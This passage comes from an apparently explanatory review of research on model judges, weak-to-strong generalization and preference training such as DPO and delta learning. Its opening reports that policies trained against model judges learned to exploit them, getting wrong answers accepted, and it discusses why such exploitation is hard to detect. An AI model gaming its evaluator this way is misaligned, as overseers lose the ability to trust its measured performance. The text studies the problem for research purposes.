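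The judges increasingly accepted wrong answers. In one, the policy correctly worked out that Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters accepted this answer.

Wang measured each judge's skill before training as its AUC, and the gap as that AUC minus the policy's accuracy. The table gives each measure's correlation with exploitation, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

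| | Judge's skill | Gap between judge and policy |
|---|---|---|
| How far exploitation eventually went | −0.69 (−0.94 to −0.14) | −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34) |
| How many updates it took to set in | 0.51 (−0.18 to 0.92) | 0.15 (−0.52 to 0.72) |

Policies exploited more skilled judges less deeply, the only one of the four correlations whose interval excludes zero. In one comparison planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its policy was fooled 3.5 times sooner, which contradicts the idea that the size of the lead determines how soon a judge is fooled. But Wang concludes that 12 pairings are too few to tell whether the judge's skill or its lead explains the results. The pairings also share judges and policies, so even these wide intervals are too narrow. The only judge smaller than its policy was about as good at solving the problems, so the results provide little evidence about judges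 that are clearly weaker than their policies.

No pairing raised accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points on average. Training on true answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave the smaller one no detectable gain. The judges therefore can't explain the smaller policy's lack of progress.

### How to show that a policy has passed its judge

Researchers could detect these successes and failures because they had the correct answers or human ratings. Developers often use a model judge because they lack such labels. They could collect a few true labels and use them to correct a large number of the judge's verdicts. But *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that such a correction can at most halve the number of true labels needed if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

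Estimating an accuracy near 50 percent to within 3 points takes about 1,070 true labels. With help from a judge no more accurate than the policy, it would still take at least about 530 true labels.

The saving is often smaller. With unlimited verdicts, the usual correction saves a share of the true labels equal to the squared correlation between the verdicts and the truth. Suppose the policy answers 80 percent of questions correctly and 80 percent of the judge's verdicts are right. If all the wrong verdicts are false rejections, the judge saves 37.5 percent of the labels. If they are all false acceptances, the judge has accepted every answer and saves nothing. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found savings below the theoretical limit. A judge whose verdicts are much more accurate than the policy's answers can save more, so the limit is least restrictive where checking is easier than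 solving.

Comparing a policy before and after training is even riskier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction that suits one model may not suit another, because the judge's error rates can differ between them. In Zhou's experiment, the judge accepted 96 percent of right answers and 65 percent of wrong ones before training. Using those rates to correct the trained policy's 94 percent pass rate gives an accuracy of more than 90 percent, but the true figure was about 20 percent.

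Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the judge's error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, which requires true labels for both sets of answers.

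## Strong models trained on labels and pairs from weak models

A judge can help train a stronger policy if it can check answers it couldn't find itself. A strong model can also learn from a judge that is worse at checking, if the labels mostly bring out what the strong model already knows. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using models related to GPT-4. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger student model on those labels. The student was nearly always more accurate than the small model. Each label covered a whole example, and most students learned to classify text rather than write it.

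### How much of the gap the student closes

Burns and colleagues also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for the student. They then measured the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak model}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak model}}$$

One of their smaller experiments used photographs. The weak model, an old image classifier called AlexNet, was 56.6 percent accurate. The student reached 64.2 percent when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9 percent when trained on correct ones. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore achieved 42 percent of the possible improvement over AlexNet (7.6 of 18.3 points).

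On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is right, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In reward modelling, where the student predicts which of two chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 percent and almost never more than 20 percent. Reward modelling is the task most like training a judge, so its figure is more relevant to policies.

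For reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student on the text of the conversations without preference labels, which raised recovery by 10 to 20 points. On the language tasks, they added a term to the loss that reinforces the student's confident predictions, even when they contradict the label. This raised median recovery from about 25 to nearly 80 percent with the smallest weak model and the largest student.

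### Errors that are easy to fit

A student that fitted its labels perfectly would reproduce all of the weak model's mistakes. Real training is short, so the student mostly picks up patterns it can already represent. If the weak model gives every long answer a failing grade, the student can learn that rule from a few examples. If the wrong labels are scattered at random, the student can fit them only by memorising each one, and until then the correct labels outweigh them.

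Burns and colleagues tested this with small classifiers that read a language model's activations on science questions. The weak classifier received only some of the activations and the student received all of them, so the student could copy the weak classifier exactly, and it ended up hardly more accurate than the weak classifier. When the researchers replaced the weak classifier's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they instead added random errors to the weak classifier's own, the student got back to roughly the weak classifier's accuracy, apparently because it filtered out the random errors but learned the weak classifier's.

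In a more extreme test, each prompt included the weak model's verdict, which made copying it trivial. Average recovery on the language tasks fell from around 20 percent to almost zero.

The errors of Yue and Vance's judges were easy to fit in this sense, because a policy can recognise a question about a former state. Small language models' mistakes seem harder to fit. Larger students agreed with these mistakes less often than smaller students did, although all were trained to match the labels. Burns and colleagues warn that human mistakes may be easier for future models to imitate, because those models will have learned from so much human writing.

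Longer training can undo the benefit. In reward modelling with a large gap between the models, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also identifies overfitting to weak labels as a main limit. For one setting, it proves under certain assumptions that the student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree, so a student that learns to agree with its teacher everywhere loses this advantage.

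### Reward models on unfamiliar preferences

A student might beat its teacher on data like its training data but not on other data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. Their teachers had 1 or 1.7 billion parameters and their students had 8 billion. They used three datasets of preferences about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained each teacher and student on one dataset, then tested both on that dataset and on the other two of the same type.

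With ordinary training on the weak labels, 9 of the 12 students beat their teachers on the dataset they had trained on. The lead over the teacher mostly survived on the other datasets too, in 22 of 24 tests. It even grew on average, from 1.2 to 2.4 points. But it varied a great deal:

| Student | Trained on | Lead over teacher there | Tested on | Lead over teacher there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Anthropic Harmless | +3.1 | RAIL | 0.0 |
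| Llama | UltraFeedback | +1.7 | Anthropic Helpful | +0.6 |
| Llama | UltraFeedback | +1.7 | HelpSteer3 | +5.8 |
| Qwen | HelpSteer3 | −3.1 | Anthropic Helpful | 0.0 |

The students fell further behind the ceiling on unfamiliar data, where they were on average 6.37 points less accurate than a strong model trained on correct labels from the dataset used for the test. To find how much of this gap came from the weak labels, Le and colleagues also tested strong models trained on correct labels from the student's own dataset. Those models were 5.22 points below the ceiling, so the weak labels accounted for only 1.15 points of the gap, or 18 percent. Weak labels lowered accuracy by about as much on familiar data, where the students were 1.01 points below the ceiling.

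Weak labels reduce accuracy far more for some pairs of datasets. The Llama student trained on weak labels for HelpSteer3 was only 54.4 percent accurate on Anthropic Helpful, where guessing would give 50. Training on correct labels would have given 61.0 percent with HelpSteer3 and 72.6 percent with Anthropic Helpful. The weak labels therefore account for 6.6 of the 18.2 points lost.

Le and colleagues reduced the average performance drop from weak labels on unfamiliar data to 0.23 points by penalising changes to the student's activations during training. They did not train any policies with these reward models.

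### Preferring a weak response to a weaker one

Those students learned from a weak model's estimate of how likely each response was to be the better one. A weak model can also supply the responses themselves. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a policy can improve by learning to prefer a poor response over a worse one, even when the policy writes better responses than either. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two responses.

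Geng and colleagues used Tülu-3-8B-SFT as their policy, an open model with 8 billion parameters already trained on example answers. Its developers had improved it with DPO on 271,000 prompts, collecting responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters and having GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used no judge. One small model wrote all the preferred responses, and an even smaller one from the same family wrote all the rejected ones. The table gives average scores on 11 tests.

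| Preference pairs | Preferred model's own score | Rejected model's own score | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original pairs, scored by GPT-4o | not comparable | not comparable | 63.0 |

The best of the weak-model datasets matched the original one. In a similar comparison, another policy, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, scored 55.0 when trained on the weak-model pairs and 54.8 when trained on the original data.

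On some tasks the small models were about as strong as the policy or stronger, which the averages don't show. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on MATH, twice the policy's initial 31.2, so the policy's rise to 42.6 doesn't show that it surpassed its data. The results on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, are better evidence that it did. Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7 and the policy 76.0, yet training on the Llama pairs raised the policy to 81.5.

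### Imitation and reversed pairs

Geng and colleagues found that preference pairs can improve a policy even when imitating the preferred responses makes it worse. They took an older preference dataset and removed every response by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. Imitating the remaining preferred responses lowered the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same responses, paired with the rejected ones, raised the original score to 64.5.

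They also trained this model to prefer its own responses to those of the 3B model, which raised its score to 64.3. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. The differences are small, but they suggest that the order of the pair matters.

A test with bold headings gave a much larger effect. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 headings per response. After training to imitate responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81.1 and turned nearly every word into a heading. Pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect. Preference pairs train the policy on which way to change but not how far, which helps when the preferred responses are more accurate and does harm when they are just longer.

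Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets, each pairing responses from two Qwen models, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. The policy's gain grew with the average difference in rating between the paired responses, then levelled off once that difference reached about 0.55. Two datasets made the policy worse. In both, the preferred responses came from a 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a model with 14 or 32 billion parameters. DPO had made both responses in these pairs less likely, which may be especially harmful when both are much better than what the policy writes.

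*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes instead that the quality of the preferred response matters more than the difference in quality between the two responses. The results of Geng and colleagues support this only when the preferred responses were well below the policy's level. Those pairs gave smaller gains than the difference in quality predicted. Once the model that wrote the preferred responses was about as good as the policy, further improvements in its responses added little.

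### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a linear classifier. Each example is a random point in $d$ dimensions, drawn from a normal distribution that is the same in every direction. A vector $\theta^*$ defines a flat boundary through the origin, and a point's true label depends on which side of the boundary it falls. Each model has its own vector, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that vector and $\theta^*$.

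For each point, the better teacher's label is preferred and the worse teacher's label is rejected. Where the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. Elsewhere, training moves the student towards the better teacher's label, whether or not it is right. On average, the student moves along the better teacher's vector minus the worse teacher's, with both scaled to length one. Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosines of the angles that the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student make with $\theta^*$. The student starts to improve if

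$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 N$$

where $N$ measures how closely the errors in that average direction line up with the student's own errors. The left side is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, however bad both are.

By the theorem, a student that meets this condition will very probably improve, given enough dimensions, large batches, small steps and a suitable stopping point. If the teachers are drawn at random from all teachers of a given accuracy, their errors are almost unrelated to the student's in high dimensions, and $N$ is close to zero. For example, with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 percent of pairs with one 70 percent accurate teacher and one 60 percent accurate teacher can improve an 80 percent accurate student.

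Language models are not drawn at random, and Kohli found that their errors are correlated. In the same example, the left side of the condition is about 0.096. If the worse teacher's errors are unrelated to the student's, but the better teacher's errors have a cosine above 0.25 with them, the condition fails and training initially makes the student worse. If both teachers' errors resemble the student's equally, the condition still holds, because the resemblance does not favour the better teacher's labels.

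### What else the pairs can teach

When one model writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one, any habit that distinguishes the two models also predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for this. If the preferred model shows some feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the rejected model in a share $p_r$, the feature alone identifies the preferred response with accuracy

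$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses headings in 80 percent of its responses and the smaller one in 20 percent, a policy can pick the preferred response 80 percent of the time by favoring headings. More data of the same kind doesn't weaken the pattern. In one dataset, the preferred response was longer in 82 percent of pairs.

Curci and colleagues got much less favourable results than Geng and colleagues. On average, OLMo2-1B-SFT gained 4.80 points from a dataset with many response models and a language model as judge, but lost 0.14 points with pairs from two fixed models. These datasets differ in both the judge and the variety of responses, so they also tried nine response models without a judge. This improved on fixed pairs for three of four policies, and raised Gemma2-2B's gain from 0.82 to 2.00 points, but the gains were still well below those from the judged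 data. Curci and colleagues used different pairs and mostly smaller policies, so they have not refuted the Tülu result, but it clearly doesn't hold for every pair of models.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had more success with reasoning. In *Decomposing the Delta*, they trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to prefer a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to a 3-billion-parameter model's, without checking any answers. The policy did about as well as when it was trained on solutions from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1, paired by whether their answers were correct. In another experiment, one model wrote all the solutions. The policy's accuracy on mathematics rose from about 71.1 to 73.0 percent when it was trained to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones, but it also rose slightly when the labels were reversed. Some of the gain from preference pairs therefore doesn't depend on which solution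 is labeled better, at least when the label reflects only the final answer.

Developers already use such pairs. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO training on pairs with reasoning from Qwen3-32B as the preferred response and reasoning from Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected one. The first attempt made the model less accurate. DPO helped only after the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the model's subnetworks.

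### Pairs that differ in one sentence

The same should hold for edited sentences, though this is an inference from experiments on whole responses. Suppose a policy writes "In 1862, Lovelace died in Paris" and a small model changes "Paris" to "London". Both sentences are false, because she died in 1852, so a perfect judge of single sentences would fail both. Training on the pair still moves the policy toward the right city. The wrong year comes before the edit, so it cancels out of the DPO loss. Mask-DPO, by contrast, needs the judge to label each sentence correctly on its own.

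A judge that scores sentences from 0 to 10, with a pass mark of 5, might never give less than 7. It would pass everything, so its J would be 0 and its pass-or-fail labels would be useless. But it might still give the better version of an edited sentence the higher score 80 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 edits, it would order 800 pairs correctly and 200 incorrectly. If its mistakes were random, the net push towards the better versions at the start of DPO would be 60 percent as strong as with perfect labels.

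As the policy learns, the wrongly ordered pairs gain weight. If the edits are similar enough for the policy to learn one margin $m$ for all of them, training settles where the two groups balance:

$$800\,\sigma(-m) = 200\,\sigma(m), \qquad m = \log 4 \approx 1.39$$

At that point, a correct pair has a weight of 0.2 and a wrong one 0.8. The policy's odds of writing the better version have grown by a factor of $4^{1/\beta}$, or 16 when $\beta$ is 0.5. A policy that originally wrote the better version 25 percent of the time would now write it 84 percent of the time, more often than the judge picks it. But if the 200 mistakes were all on edits to dates, the policy could learn to prefer the worse version of every date.

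The closest evidence comes from the Tülu experiment, where the rule of preferring the larger model's response agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5 percent of pairs. When Geng and colleagues relabelled the pairs with GPT-4o's choices, the policy scored 62.9, compared with 63.4 under the rule. Replacing about a fifth of the labels with those of a much stronger judge did not improve the policy overall, although GPT-4o's choices aren't always right either.

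No experiment seems to have tested this with single-sentence edits by weak models. Geng and colleagues suggest making pairs by having people lightly edit weak responses or by deliberately damaging existing text, but they tried neither. They also cite Yao and colleagues (2024), who found that training a model to prefer less wrong answers to more wrong ones improved the biographies it wrote, but those pairs compared whole responses.

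Edits could reduce the problem of style, because changing "Paris" to "London" leaves little difference in style for the policy to learn. This advantage disappears if the editing model also tends to change the style. If 80 percent of its corrected sentences contain a hedge such as "reportedly", compared with 20 percent of the originals, hedging predicts the preferred version as accurately as the judge in the example does. The policy might then learn to hedge everything, much as the Llama model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading.
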